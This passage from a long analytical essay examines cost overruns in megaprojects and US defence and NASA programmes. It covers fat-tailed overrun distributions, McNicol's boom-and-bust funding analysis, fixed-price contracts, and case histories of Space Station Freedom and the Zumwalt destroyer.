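| Solar power | 41 | 1.01 | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 1.12 | 7% |
| Pipelines | 437 | 1.14 | 10% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 1.15 | 10% |
| Defence | 115 | 1.52 | 20% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 1.60 | 42% |
| Information technology (IT) | 5,360 | 1.73 | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 2.20 | 55% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 3.33 | 52% |

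IT projects cost 1.73 times their estimates on average, though only 18 percent of them went above 1.5 times, so some of those must have gone far above it. If the other 82 percent cost what their sponsors expected, on average, those 18 percent must have cost about five times their estimates. By the same calculation, the aerospace projects above 1.5 cost about 2.4 times their estimates and the defence projects about 3.6 times. Large overruns are much more common in aerospace than in IT, but those in IT tend to be larger.

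Statisticians say that a distribution has a fat tail when extreme values are much more common than they would be under a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted the overruns to a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a project's cost ratio exceeds some value x is

P(X > x) = (m ÷ x)^α

where m is the ratio at which the tail begins and α measures how quickly the tail thins out. For the four project types with the lowest overruns, they estimated an α of 2.63. For the other 19, taken together, it was 0.97. The table shows what this would mean for 1,000 projects that have already passed a given ratio within the tail.

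| | α = 2.63 | α = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that also pass twice that ratio | 162 | 511 |
| Projects that also pass ten times that ratio | 2 | 107 |

When α is 1 or less, the distribution has an infinite mean. An overrun ten times larger is then at most about ten times rarer, so the rare, very large overruns add at least as much to the total as the many smaller ones, and the total grows without limit as the range extends to larger overruns. Real projects cannot have infinite costs, because sponsors run out of money or cancel them, so the fitted curve must fail at some point. An average taken from past projects of this kind may be unstable, because one more extreme project can move it a long way, even in a sample of hundreds.

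When a few projects overrun far more than the rest, the mean overrun is a poor guide for anyone with a single project and a fixed budget. Suppose ten projects have equal estimates, and nine finish on budget while one costs six times its estimate. The mean ratio of final cost to estimate is 1.5 and the median is 1.0. A sponsor who budgeted 1.5 times the estimate for each would give nine projects 50% more than they needed and the tenth only a quarter of what it needed. A ministry that pays for all ten could move money between them, so the mean is the right figure for its total budget. The manager of one project needs to know the chance of exceeding the budget and how large the overrun could be, which the mean does not show.

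The gap between mean and median is also large for weapons programmes. For those of the 1980s, Jones and colleagues found that the ratio of actual to planned total spending had a mean of 1.54 and a median of 0.98. More than half therefore spent less than planned, although some did so by buying fewer units. How often projects overrun also depends heavily on the sample. In the data of Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 5,596 of the 11,011 projects (51 percent) went over their estimates, compared with nine in ten in Flyvbjerg's earlier sample of transport projects.

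Flyvbjerg and colleagues took data only from written records, obtained from project owners and from public sources such as audits and academic studies. They suspect that the sample makes projects look better than they are, because organisations that keep good records and share them are usually better managed. Audits may bias the sample the other way, since auditors have more reason to examine projects in trouble. The researchers report that the fat tails appeared whichever type of source they used, which is some reassurance.

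The baseline is the final investment decision because it shows what the people who approved a project knew. *Megaprojects and Risk* uses the decision to build for the same reason. The later figure from the contract award was avoided because bidders often bid too low.

### Projects built from repeated modules

Flyvbjerg and colleagues think modular design explains why solar, wind, electricity transmission and pipelines have the best results. A module is a unit whose parts are closely connected to each other and only loosely connected to anything outside it. Builders make a solar farm from arrays, arrays from panels and panels from solar cells, and they can add more of each without redesigning the others. A problem in one module mostly stays there. Nuclear power stations and Olympic Games are at the other extreme, and planners design much of each one from scratch.

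Repetition also helps people learn. In the 1930s the engineer Theodore Wright observed that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by 20 percent each time total production doubled. At that rate, the eighth aircraft takes about half as much labour as the first. The cost of solar panels has also fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling. Repetition should make estimates more accurate too, because the estimator has just seen the same module built many times.

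The researchers grouped the four types as "modular natives", projects that are modular from the start, and compared them with all the others. The mean ratio was 1.12 for the modular group and 1.54 for the rest. The ratio exceeded 1.5 in 8 percent of modular projects and 19 percent of the others.

The way the groups were formed weakens this comparison. The paper argues that there is no generally accepted measure of modularity, so it classifies project types by judgement, and the four it calls modular are also the four with the lowest average overruns. Any group made up of the four lowest averages would beat the rest. The paper gives engineering reasons for the label, but the boundary is hard to defend from the figures, since pipelines count as modular with an average of 1.14 and roads, at 1.15, do not. IT projects also make up more than half of the second group. Without them, its mean falls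 to 1.33, much closer to the modular group's 1.12 but still clearly above it. The solar figure comes from only 41 projects, one of which went above 1.5.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that nobody should fully accept a theory on the basis of one dataset and one study. They ask other researchers to repeat the test with more types of project, including data centres, which they consider modular but have too few records of.

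A study of Air Force weapons programmes gives the idea some independent support, although it did not measure modularity in this sense. *Program Characteristics That Contribute to Cost Growth* (Lorell, Payne and Mehta, 2017) compared six programmes that had extreme cost growth with four that had little. The six tended to be much larger and more complex, and three of the four had smaller development estimates at the start. The researchers advised the Air Force to split large, complex programmes into smaller, simpler parts where it could. With only ten programmes, they could not separate the effect of size from that of complexity or new technology.

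Davis (2010), in *Incorporating System Complexity to Improve Development Cost Estimates*, studied 176 completed weapon programmes. He treated each development contract as one part of a system and counted the possible connections between pairs of contracts. A programme with n contracts has n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, which is 15 for six contracts and 66 for twelve. Development costs grew more in programmes with more connections, especially when the Pentagon also added work along the way. When it added little, a few more contracts could help at first because each firm specialised, but the gain soon disappeared.

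Davis's result limits what a sponsor can achieve by dividing a programme up. Twelve different parts that must work together have more connections to manage than six, so a change in one part has more ways to disrupt another. Using copies of one part that hardly affect one another avoids most of this problem. The advice of Lorell and colleagues therefore works best when the smaller parts are useful separately, or when engineers can settle the connections between them early and leave them unchanged.

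### Cancelled programmes and changed quantities

Samples of completed projects leave out cancelled ones. Jones and colleagues started with 409 programmes and dropped 26 because the Pentagon had terminated them. They dropped another 129 because the records lacked Milestone B data, and nobody can tell whether those were better or worse than average. In *Influences on the Timing and Frequency of Cancellations and Truncations* (2017), McNicol, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, found that the Pentagon, Congress or the White House cancelled 58 (19 percent) of the 312 programmes that entered full development between 1965 and 2009, on average five and a half years after approval.

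McNicol could estimate unit cost growth for 25 of the cancelled programmes. Ten of them (40 percent) had growth above 50 percent by their last usable report, compared with 43 of 156 completed programmes (28 percent). The true difference may be larger, since the estimates miss any growth between the last report and the cancellation. Omitting cancelled programmes therefore probably makes the record look somewhat better than it was. But five of the 25 had costs below their baseline, so overruns were not the only reason for cancelling, and shrinking defence budgets explain some of the other cancellations.

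Cancelling or cutting a programme can appear as a saving in the Pentagon's reported costs. When the Army ended its M-10 Booker combat vehicle, the programme's reported cost fell by 62 percent. The cost of the Navy's Constellation class of frigates also fell when the Navy reduced it from 20 ships to two after years of design changes. GAO left both programmes out of its list of the largest decreases because they had been cancelled or cut, but they still lower the total of the Pentagon's reported costs.

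Changes in quantity distort the figures even when a programme survives. The C-130 AMP was meant to modernise the electronics of 519 transport aircraft. The Pentagon bought upgrades for only nine, and the cost per aircraft rose from $7.26 million to $255.18 million. Total cost fell from about $3.8 billion to $2.3 billion, so a table of total costs shows the programme 39 percent under its estimate. Jones and colleagues excluded it as an outlier from their comparison of unit costs but kept it in their comparison of total costs. There they excluded only the DDG 51 destroyer, because the Navy had raised its planned purchase from 14 ships to 95.

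Extreme cuts in quantity are not typical. McNicol found that the median of 162 completed programmes bought exactly the quantity planned at approval, and about 60 percent bought at least 90 percent of it. Twenty-four, or about one in seven, bought less than half, including the F-22 fighter programme, which bought 29 percent. McNicol found no clear line between programmes cut this deeply and cancelled ones.

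### Which promise gave way most often

Programmes missed cost targets most often, schedule targets less often and performance targets least often. In the 1960s sample, every programme with a cost ratio overran on cost, while some finished on time or early. The 1970s averages followed the same order.

This order applies to the cost of each unit. Dews and colleagues found that the total cost of their 31 programmes with cost data, adjusted for inflation, had stayed very close to the original plan, because cuts in quantity almost exactly offset the increases from all other causes. In effect, the Pentagon had something close to a fixed budget across the portfolio, and it bought fewer weapons when unit costs rose.

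Deliveries also slowed. Dews and colleagues studied 34 American aircraft built over about 30 years. The time from the start of development to the first flight had hardly changed, but the time between delivery of the first aircraft and the 200th had more than doubled. Factories could generally have built the aircraft faster, but monthly production funding had stayed almost level while each aircraft became more expensive, so the services spread their purchases over a longer period. A measure of schedule that stops at the first delivery would not include this delay.

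The evidence that performance usually stayed close to plan is older and more limited than the evidence on cost. It comes from the two RAND studies, which covered 56 systems in total, none later than the 1970s and not all with performance data. The recent statistics from Jones and colleagues, GAO, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues cover cost or delivery dates, so they would not show whether a programme had dropped a function.

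Since 2018 the Pentagon has used a faster procedure, the middle tier of acquisition, for prototypes and weapons that it intends to finish within five years. GAO found that 18 of 40 programmes entered it between 2018 and 2025 with immature technology. GAO's 2025 report examined seven former programmes that had started with immature technology, and none was ready for production or use when its work under the procedure ended. The F-15EX fighter, whose critical technologies were already mature, moved to full production within five years.

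## Comparisons of programmes under tight and generous funding

American defence spending has alternated between tight and generous periods often enough to compare weapon programmes approved in each, although programmes were not randomly assigned to them. In *Root Causes of Cost Growth in Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, McNicol (2022) grouped 156 completed programmes by whether the defence budget was tight (a bust) or growing (a boom) when the Pentagon approved full development. He measured growth in unit cost from the baseline, corrected for inflation and quantity.

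The Pentagon does not publish the spending limits it gives the services, so McNicol used political events to date funding booms and busts. The first boom began after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 and ended after Congress passed a deficit-control law in December 1985. The second began after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He counted all other years between 1965 and 2009 as busts.

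| Cycle (fiscal years) | Average growth, approved in a bust | Average growth, approved in a boom |
|---|---|---|
| 1965–1986 | 46% (65 programmes) | 18% (35 programmes) |
| 1987–2009 | 37% (45 programmes) | 2% (11 programmes) |

The gap also appears within each service. *Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (McNicol, 2018), an earlier analysis that included unfinished programmes, found average cost growth of 59 percent for Army programmes approved in busts and 12 percent for those approved in booms. The figures were 34 and 12 percent for the Navy, and 61 and 16 percent for the Air Force.

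### From competition to cost growth

McNicol traces the gap to competition for money inside each service. Senior officials review programmes one at a time, and the approval process does not limit how much new spending they can approve in a year. The limit comes from the annual budget, when the secretary of defence sets a ceiling that all of a service's plans must fit under. In a bust, a programme manager may realise, or hear from superiors, that a programme with a realistic estimate would not get funded.

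By then the programme is usually 12 to 18 months from approval. Changing the weapon's requirements would mean going through a slow bureaucratic process, but the programme office controls its own cost estimate and can lower it without changing the weapon. It can assume that the factory will cut its costs faster than factories usually do, or that future budgets will pay for large annual orders, which are cheaper per unit. For an aircraft, it can also assume a low weight, since estimators use weight to predict cost.

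McNicol models the manager as choosing the combination of assumptions that brings the estimate under the limit with the least risk to the programme. If C is the realistic cost and L is the highest cost that can still win funding, the growth already built into the baseline is

C ÷ L − 1

A programme that will realistically cost $12 billion but can get only $10 billion in funding starts with 20 percent cost growth built into its baseline, before anything has gone wrong.

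The approving official could reject such a baseline. The review takes about six months and involves hundreds of people, and a separate Pentagon office makes its own cost estimate. But officials seldom intervened. McNicol cites a study that located the records of 25 programmes approved between 1985 and 1998. Cost came up in only eight of these reviews, and the official accepted the service's estimate in five of those. The official ordered a change to the programme or its funding in at most three of the 25.

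Arguments about an estimate often depend on obscure technical points and are rarely settled. McNicol adds that in a bust the services had no attractive alternative to an optimistic baseline. They could have started fewer programmes, which might have closed factories and design teams, or settled for less capable weapons. An optimistic baseline let them start several advanced programmes at once and face the cost later, usually towards the end of development or early in production, when the service recognised the higher unit cost and cut its annual orders to stay within its budget.

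Estimators used the same methods and faced the same reviews in booms as in busts, yet their estimates were much more accurate on average in booms. McNicol concludes that the ordinary uncertainty of forecasting cannot explain why 36 of the 110 programmes approved in busts had cost growth above 50 percent.

Choosing the programmes with the lowest estimates could still explain part of the gap, even if managers were not optimistic, because this selection has more effect when services can afford fewer programmes. The Pentagon started 6.3 programmes a year in busts, compared with 8.5 in booms. McNicol has no record of what the managers believed, and the independent estimates for this period are not public, so his data are consistent with both explanations. Under either one, a baseline approved when money is tight is more likely to be too low.

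### The regression

Programmes approved in busts and booms also differed in other ways, such as how long they lasted and which procurement rules applied, so McNicol used a regression to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant.

| Factor | Effect on unit cost growth (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in a boom | −22.7 | 0.07 |
| High priority | −16.2 | 0.07 |
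| Each later year in a boom | +3.7 | 0.02 |
| Each later year in a bust | +0.6 | 0.49 |

The regression starts from a baseline of 78.3 percent cost growth, for a low-priority programme approved in the bust of 1965–1969. It subtracts between 54 and 84 points for programmes approved later, depending on the procurement rules in force, and adds 3.7 points for each year in a boom and 0.6 for each other year. A typical programme ran for 13 years. If the Pentagon approved one in a bust under the rules of the 1970s, and three of those years fell in a boom, the predicted growth is 37 percent (78.3 − 58.5 + 3 × 3.7 + 10 × 0.6). The prediction for the same programme approved in a boom is 14 percent.

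A p-value of 0.07 means that if the factor had no real effect, an effect at least this large would appear by chance about seven times in 100, which falls just short of the usual 5 percent standard. The regression accounts for a quarter of the variation in cost growth between programmes (R-squared of 0.25). The 2018 version left out seven unusual programmes and did not include priority. It put the effect of approval in a boom at −28.7 points, with a p-value of 0.009. The direction and rough size of the effect are therefore fairly stable, but the strength of the evidence depends on the details of the analysis.

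McNicol counted a programme as high priority if it bought something central to one of the service's main combat missions, such as the F-22. These programmes had less cost growth, which fits his theory, because a high-priority programme has less need of a low estimate. Others had argued the opposite, that services would set especially low estimates for popular programmes to free money for less popular ones.

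The regression gives a less clear picture of how much cost growth came from unrealistic baselines. McNicol calculates that they added an average of 11.7 points to programmes approved in busts, just under a third of the 37 percent average for bust years from 1970 on. He still concludes that they were the largest source of cost growth, and their share was more than half in older Pentagon data. In 2018 he estimated that they accounted for about 21 points out of 37 in the bust of 1987–2002. The regression also implies that high-priority programmes approved in booms had baselines well above their real cost, which is hard to believe and suggests that the model is only a rough fit.

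### Growth in later boom years

After approval, costs grew mainly when money was available. McNicol suggests that a military service with more money might add capability to a weapon or repair an underfunded programme. The regression cannot separate the two explanations.

His 2018 study gives an example of each. In December 2002 the Pentagon told the Global Broadcast System, a satellite communications programme, to move to internet technology, and it received extra war funding to speed up production of the new equipment. Unit cost rose, but the Pentagon was buying more. SBIRS-High, a missile-warning satellite programme, had an unrealistic baseline. About a third of the growth in its unit procurement cost came before the boom that began in 2003, and most of the rest came during it, without an increase in capability.

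The best data on the causes come from a Pentagon office that separated cost growth caused by errors from growth caused by decisions to change what a weapon could do. For 88 programmes approved in busts, errors accounted for 22 percentage points of growth and changes in capability for 12. For 35 programmes approved in the boom of the 1980s, errors accounted for 4 points and changes in capability for 11. The office counted growth in all years, so its data do not show exactly what the later boom money paid for. But they suggest that most of the growth in programmes approved in busts paid for capability already in the baseline.

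McNicol also compared programmes approved in busts that finished before the next boom with those that continued into one. Excluding programmes approved under the procurement regimes of 1965–1969 and 1994–2000, average cost growth was 15 percent for the 16 that finished earlier and 45 percent for the 55 that reached a boom. Longer programmes have more time to overrun, which explains part of the difference. The pattern was reversed for programmes approved in 1965–1969, where average growth was 87 percent for the 12 that finished before a boom and 34 percent for the four that reached one.

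Another version of the regression let the yearly effect depend on when the programme began. A boom year added 4.7 points of growth to programmes approved in a bust and reduced growth by about 1 point in those approved in a boom. This suggests that services used the extra money to make up for earlier shortages, either by paying for promised work they had underfunded or by restoring features they had left out at approval.

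The programmes that finished within a bust may therefore have had little cost growth because nobody had money to fix them. McNicol suggests that in a bust, programmes fall short on performance instead of growing in cost. This would be a scope cut that is not visible in his cost figures, but he has no performance data to test the idea.

### What the comparison leaves out

The comparison covers only two busts and two booms. Other changes between those periods, such as in the kinds of weapon the Pentagon wanted, could have contributed to the difference. McNicol also treats funding as equally tight in every bust year, although budgets varied a good deal within each period.

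The 2 percent figure for the second boom is probably too low. It covers only 11 programmes, all approved between 2003 and 2009 and finished by 2016, so none took much longer than the median of 13 years, and slower programmes, which tend to have more growth, are missing. Leaving out unfinished programmes can make a large difference. For programmes approved in 1994–2000, McNicol's 19 completed programmes had average growth of 31 percent. In *Further Evidence on the Effect of Acquisition Policy and Process*, McNicol, Tate and colleagues (2016) included unfinished programmes and found 78 percent for 27 programmes, although they measured only the cost of buying the weapons, not of developing them.

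The cost comparison also leaves out cancelled programmes, so it misses some of the effect of tight budgets. The Pentagon cancelled 2.3 programmes a year in periods when procurement funding was falling rapidly, compared with 0.68 a year when it was stable or rising.

### Unstable yearly funding

A programme's budget can also change from year to year, whether funding is tight or generous. *Preliminary Observations on Program Instability* (Rebentisch, 1996) reports a survey of government managers of American military programmes, most of them in the Air Force. The survey received 133 replies, a response rate of about 30 percent, and Rebentisch analysed 104 from managers of individual projects. These managers attributed cost growth of 2.4 percent a year to unstable budgets, about as much as they attributed to technical difficulties (2.6 percent) and changes in requirements (2.7 percent). Budget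 changes also accounted for 9 percentage points of an average schedule slip of 34 percent.

At that rate, unstable funding would add about 19 percent over the 7.75 years that the average programme took to reach first operational use. But the figure depends on the managers' judgement, and a manager whose programme has overrun has a reason to blame the budget. Managers whose programmes had little cost growth rated budget changes as much less important. Their funding may have been more stable, or they may have had less cost growth to explain.

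McNicol's regression only weakly supports the survey. The estimated growth was 0.6 points for each bust year after approval, which is not distinguishable from zero. Both results can be right, because a small budget can be steady and a programme can lose funding suddenly in a boom. But Rebentisch did not compare the managers' answers with the programmes' actual budgets, so his 2.4 percent is better read as what managers believed than as a measured effect.

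### Fixed-price development contracts

A buyer can also try to fix a budget through a fixed-price contract. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, told the services to use total package procurement wherever practicable. Firms competed for a single contract that covered development, production and usually some maintenance at fixed prices. McNicol and colleagues report that by 1966 McNamara had concluded that this was not a practicable way to buy major weapons. David Packard ruled out total package procurement in 1969 and discouraged fixed prices for development.

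Average growth in unit cost was 74 percent for the 16 completed programmes approved in 1965–1969 and 37 percent for the 49 approved in the bust that followed. The change in contracts was only part of the reason for the drop, since Packard's other reforms began at the same time. The Pentagon dropped the ban on total package procurement in 1977 and later used similar contracts for three programmes approved in the boom of the 1980s. Unit cost grew by 57 percent for the C-17 transport aircraft, 70 percent for the T-45 training aircraft and 123 percent for the JSTARS radar aircraft. McNicol finds that excluding these three lowers average growth for programmes approved in 1983–1986 from 20 to 12 percent. His figures measure what the Pentagon paid, so the fixed prices did not protect it from higher costs.

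The A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for the Navy's carriers, shows what can happen when suppliers cannot absorb an overrun. In 1988 General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas accepted a fixed-price development contract with a ceiling of about $4.8 billion. They later told the Navy that they would exceed the ceiling by more than they could afford. The Pentagon refused to rescue the programme, and the Navy cancelled it in January 1991, before any aircraft had flown. The government had paid about $2.7 billion and demanded half of it back. The lawsuit ended in 2014, when General Dynamics and Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas, agreed to provide aircraft and other credits worth $400 million. The companies also lost money, but taxpayers bore most of what the government had spent.

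Boeing had to pay all costs above the $4.9 billion ceiling in its 2011 contract to develop the KC-46, a refuelling tanker for the Air Force, and has since recorded losses of more than $7 billion on the programme. The Air Force avoided those costs, but Boeing missed a 2017 deadline to deliver 18 tankers and delivered the first in January 2019. The Air Force also accepted tankers with a faulty camera system, which crews use to guide the refuelling boom, and Boeing agreed to replace the system at its own expense. Boeing's managers have since said they do not intend to sign more fixed-price development contracts, so future buyers may have to carry more of the risk.

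### Cost-capped science missions

NASA started its Discovery programme in 1992 to fly smaller planetary missions more often. A scientist proposes a complete mission, and NASA selects it on condition that it stays within a cost cap. Lunar Prospector, launched in 1998, shows how well this can work. It mapped the Moon from orbit with a small set of instruments and cost about $63 million. The team designed a modest mission from the start, so they did not need to cut a larger one.

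Dawn, which NASA selected in 2001 to visit the asteroid Vesta and the dwarf planet Ceres, had more trouble under its cost cap. The team dropped a laser altimeter and a magnetometer to save money, but technical problems still delayed the launch and raised the expected cost by about 20 percent, from $373 million to $446 million. NASA cancelled the mission in March 2006, after spending about $257 million, and reinstated it later the same month. Dawn launched in 2007, orbited both bodies and achieved its main aims.

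NASA's overall science budget is also limited, so money for one overrun has to come from elsewhere. InSight, a Mars lander, missed its 2016 launch because of a leak in its seismometer, and the two-year delay cost $153.8 million. NASA said the extra cost would not cancel any current mission but might leave fewer opportunities for new ones. In 2022 it postponed VERITAS, a mission to Venus, by at least three years, partly to free money and staff for Psyche, an asteroid mission that had missed its launch date. These cases show that when one mission exceeds its cap, part of the burden can fall on missions that did not cause the overrun, though they do not show how often missions in the programme overrun.

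### Whether a cap lowers total cost

A cap can lower total cost if the sponsor sets it before the design and the team plans a smaller project, as with Lunar Prospector. It does much less to reduce the cost of work the sponsor has already promised and underestimated. On fixed-price contracts the supplier may pay for the overrun, as Boeing did, but the buyer can still receive the product late or not at all.

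McNicol made the only published estimate of the extra cost of accommodating overruns, for example by stretching out production, when weapons are bought within a limited defence budget. He put it at 2 to 8 percent of the total cost of the Pentagon's major programmes, and later work suggests that the upper figure could be higher. With realistic baselines, the Pentagon would have run fewer programmes at a time and bought their weapons faster, and over the years the same money would have bought 2 to 8 percent more. The extra cost is much smaller than the average cost growth of programmes approved when funding was tight, which was 37 to 46 percent. McNicol thinks that much of the growth caused by unrealistic baselines is cost that the weapons would have had anyway, which the Pentagon recognises late and usually covers by delaying, shrinking or cancelling other purchases.

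## Three hardware programmes that outgrew their budgets

Averages across many programmes show how much costs grow, but not what managers give up or when. Official records for three American programmes show both the costs and what managers gave up, year by year. Space Station Freedom had yearly spending limits and lost functions at every redesign. The Navy cut most of the planned Zumwalt destroyers. The James Webb Space Telescope kept most of its capability because NASA found more money and delayed the launch.

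### Space Station Freedom

In January 1984 President Reagan told NASA to build a permanently occupied space station within a decade. Its crew would repair satellites and do research in materials and life sciences, and Europe, Canada and Japan would supply laboratories and a robot arm. NASA told Congress the American part would cost about $8 billion in 1984 prices. It had not yet chosen among eight possible designs and said it could not give a reliable figure until it had done preliminary studies.

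GAO (1991) traced how the plan changed from one budget to the next. The last row of the table comes from NASA's *Space Station Freedom Restructuring Plan Completed* (1991).

| Date of plan | Estimate ($ billion, 1984 prices) | Permanent crew from | Power for users | Change in scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1984 | 8.0 | 1994 | Not stated | Six to eight American crew, two satellites and a satellite repair garage |
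| Early 1987 | 12.2 | April 1995 | 50 kW | Garage, one satellite and extra power moved to a later phase |
| Early 1988 | 12.8 | April 1996 | 45 kW | No major change |
| Early 1989 | 13.0 | April 1996 | 45 kW | No major change |
| Early 1990 | 12.3 | March 1997 | 30 kW | Second satellite moved to another budget, 38 smaller changes |
| March 1991 | Not stated | Fiscal year 2000 | 30 kW | Crew cut to four, American modules about 40 percent shorter |

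The first large increase came when NASA priced an actual design in a detailed review, which put the full station at $14.5 billion, 81 percent above the 1984 figure of $8 billion. NASA decided it could not afford this and split the station into two phases. The $12.2 billion in the table covers only the first phase and leaves out $600 million of early design work that the 1984 figure included. The published growth of 52 percent therefore compares the cost of a smaller station with the estimate for a larger one.

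Money also arrived more slowly than NASA had planned. Between fiscal years 1985 and 1991 it asked for $8.9 billion and received $5.7 billion, or 64 percent. In the worst year, 1988, it received $392 million of the $1,055 million it had requested. NASA delayed the whole assembly schedule by a year and said this was a major reason the estimate rose from $12.2 billion to $12.8 billion. The requests may have been too ambitious, since funding still grew more than twelvefold in six years. Lawmakers also had doubts about the design and NASA's control of the programme.

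In 1989 NASA reviewed the programme to prepare for further cuts. GAO reported both the early savings and the later effects of the changes, which makes it possible to distinguish real savings from postponed costs.

| Change in 1989 | Estimated saving ($ million) | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Use direct current throughout the power system | 61.9 | Power system 6 percent more efficient |
| Drop one of two airlocks | 23.1 | Less weight to launch, with spares for the remaining airlock |
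| Drop a test of a new type of generator | 17.0 | None at the station's reduced size |
| Drop a new space suit | 70.7 | 7,701 pounds more to launch and 676 more hours of maintenance |
| Delay full electrical power by nine months | 22.1 | $19.6 million more by 2000, mostly inflation |
| Delay oxygen and water recycling by 32 months | 6.9 | $18 million more by 2000 |
| Switch the thrusters to a simpler fuel | 40.3 | About $114 million for new ground facilities, and heavier resupply flights |

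The first three changes saved money, and the last two cost more than they saved. NASA made some of the changes, including the fuel switch, mainly for technical reasons. It also lost about $43 million already spent on deleted items, and the review cost another $51 million.

NASA reported that its estimate of direct costs had fallen from $19.0 billion to $18.5 billion, this time in the prices of the years when it would spend the money. But it had moved a satellite and its launch, worth about $0.9 billion, to its science budget. Without that transfer, the estimate would have risen. When GAO added shuttle flights, ground facilities, staff and operations, the total rose from $31.2 billion to $38.3 billion. Most of the increase was the cost of supporting users on a partly built station, because the review had delayed completion by 18 months.

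Congress then set a firmer limit in its spending law for fiscal year 1991, telling NASA to plan on yearly growth of no more than 10 percent and a maximum of $2.6 billion a year. That allowed $11.4 billion for 1991 to 1995, instead of the $13.8 billion NASA had planned to spend. NASA estimated that the finished station would cost $2.8 billion a year to run, not counting shuttle flights, so it could not have operated under the cap set for building it.

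NASA responded with its plan of March 1991. Some of the cuts made the remaining work cheaper. Workers could fit out and test the shorter modules on the ground, and building the station's long supporting frame there would halve the time astronauts spent on assembly in space. Other cuts only removed capability. NASA reduced the crew from eight to four, stopped work on mountings for large external instruments and postponed permanent occupation to fiscal year 2000. Its chief scientist, Lennard Fisk, called the smaller station "better for science", but the *Los Angeles Times*, in *Experts’ Report Could Doom Space Station*, wrote that the project seemed to have lost the support of the scientists who would use it. GAO's *Questions Remain on the Costs, Uses, and Risks* reported that, of the eight justifications NASA had given for the station in 1984, only its use as a laboratory remained by 1991.

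NASA then drew on the station's reserves, which GAO's *Space Station* (1992) puts at $3.2 billion in March 1992. A month later NASA committed $1.1 billion of this to new requirements, and nearly all of the remainder was for 1995 and later. In another report titled *Space Station* (1993), GAO estimated that the station would cost $43 billion through 2000, compared with NASA's estimate of $31.3 billion, and at least $78 billion more to support through 2027.

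In March 1993 President Clinton gave NASA 90 days to design a cheaper space station, and the White House set spending targets of $5, $7 and $9 billion for the next five fiscal years. The Advisory Committee on the Redesign of the Space Station's *Final Report to the President* (1993) compared three designs. Building any of them to hold a permanent crew would cost between $11.9 billion and $13.3 billion over those years. The only stage within the targets was an orbiting power supply that a shuttle could dock with, and the committee did not think it was worth building.

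The committee also examined why Freedom had cost so much. On one of the main contracts, new requirements and schedule slips due to "stop and go" funding accounted for 80 percent of five years' cost growth. This doesn't show how much the funding alone contributed, since NASA could have refused some of the requirements. The committee said the new designs would save $6 billion to $10 billion, mostly through leaner management. That is roughly how much less they would cost than the $25.1 billion that NASA's independent assessors expected Freedom to need. Compared with the programme's own figure of $20.0 billion, which left out a crew emergency return vehicle, they would save only $0.7 billion to $4.8 billion.

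In June 1993 the House of Representatives voted 216 to 215 against an amendment to end the space station programme, the *Los Angeles Times* (1993) reported. Five days later an attempt to remove the station's funding failed by 220 to 196, according to the American Institute of Physics's *House Approves Space Station Funding; Outlook on SSC, NSF* (1993).

Freedom never flew. By November NASA and the Russian space agency had agreed to combine the redesigned station with Russian modules, and the result became the International Space Station. Officials expected the partnership to save $2 billion. GAO's *Space Station* (1994) calculated that changes to accommodate the Russians would cost at least $1.4 billion and hardware that Russia would not supply after all would cost $400 million, which together would use up nearly all of the savings.

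The new station was capped at $2.1 billion a year and $17.4 billion in total until the end of assembly. NASA kept within these limits partly by changing what they covered. GAO's 1997 *Space Station* reports that NASA transferred work to others, deferred work, redefined when assembly would be complete, and kept some of the funding outside the cap. The first crew, of three people, moved in during November 2000, six years later than Reagan had wanted.

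### The Zumwalt destroyer

In the 1990s the US Navy planned to buy a new class of 32 destroyers to attack targets on land. Each would have two guns that could fire guided shells more than 100 kilometres, a hull that was hard to detect by radar and a much smaller crew than existing ships. The Navy also intended them to cost less than its standard destroyer, the Arleigh Burke class. The U.S. Navy's *December 2021 Selected Acquisition Report* (2022) covers the programme's later history.

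| Date | Ships | Total cost ($ billion, 2005 prices) | Cost per ship ($ billion) | First complete ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2005, first baseline | 10 | 31.5 | 3.15 | Expected September 2012 |
| March 2011, new baseline | 3 | 19.2 | 6.40 | Expected April 2014 |
| December 2021 | 3 | 20.3 | 6.78 | Delivered April 2020 |

The baseline already covered fewer than a third of the ships in the original plan, so a comparison with it leaves out that first reduction. For the same reason, the Navy's cost report does not show the often quoted drop from 32 ships to three.

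The Zumwalt destroyer combined a new hull, electric drive, new radars, new guns and extensive automation. The Navy tested models of ten major subsystems before setting the baseline, but still listed software, combat-system integration and the cost of the radar and guns as major risks. Its priorities then changed, and in July 2008 it asked Congress to end the class early and resume buying Arleigh Burke destroyers. A later study concluded that a modified Arleigh Burke was the most cost-effective ship for defence against aircraft and missiles. Cost growth may have made the decision easier, but the Navy would have had a reason to cut the class even if the ships had stayed on budget.

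The decision to buy only three ships more than doubled the cost of each, so the programme breached the legal limits on unit cost that Congress had set. The rise of $3.6 billion per ship has three parts:

| Source of the increase | $ billion per ship |
|---|---|
| Planned development cost spread over three ships instead of ten | 1.9 |
| Growth in development cost | 0.3 |
| Higher cost of building each ship | 1.4 |

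More than half of the increase would have occurred even without overruns. The cut also accounts for some of the $1.4 billion, since the first ships of a class usually cost the most to build. The Navy gave up seven ships that the baseline priced at about $16.3 billion to build, but the programme's total cost fell by only $11.2 billion.

After the breach, the Pentagon approved a new baseline, which the Navy's report now treats as the original. The report therefore shows unit cost growth of 5.9 percent, compared with 115 percent against the 2005 baseline.

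The Pentagon also removed one of the ship's radars, the volume search radar, from the design in 2010. In 2013 the Navy replaced the planned composite upper structure on the third ship with a steel one because it could not agree an affordable price with the shipyard that made the composite version. These changes reduced what the Navy had to buy, and the report shows no later costs from them.

The cut in numbers had a worse effect on the guns, which used a special guided shell that no other ship could fire. The factory could have spread its fixed costs over a large order for the 64 guns on 32 destroyers, but three destroyers had only six. The defence website Military Machine puts the eventual price at about $800,000 a shell. The Navy cancelled the ammunition in 2016, which avoided that expense but left the guns with nothing to fire.

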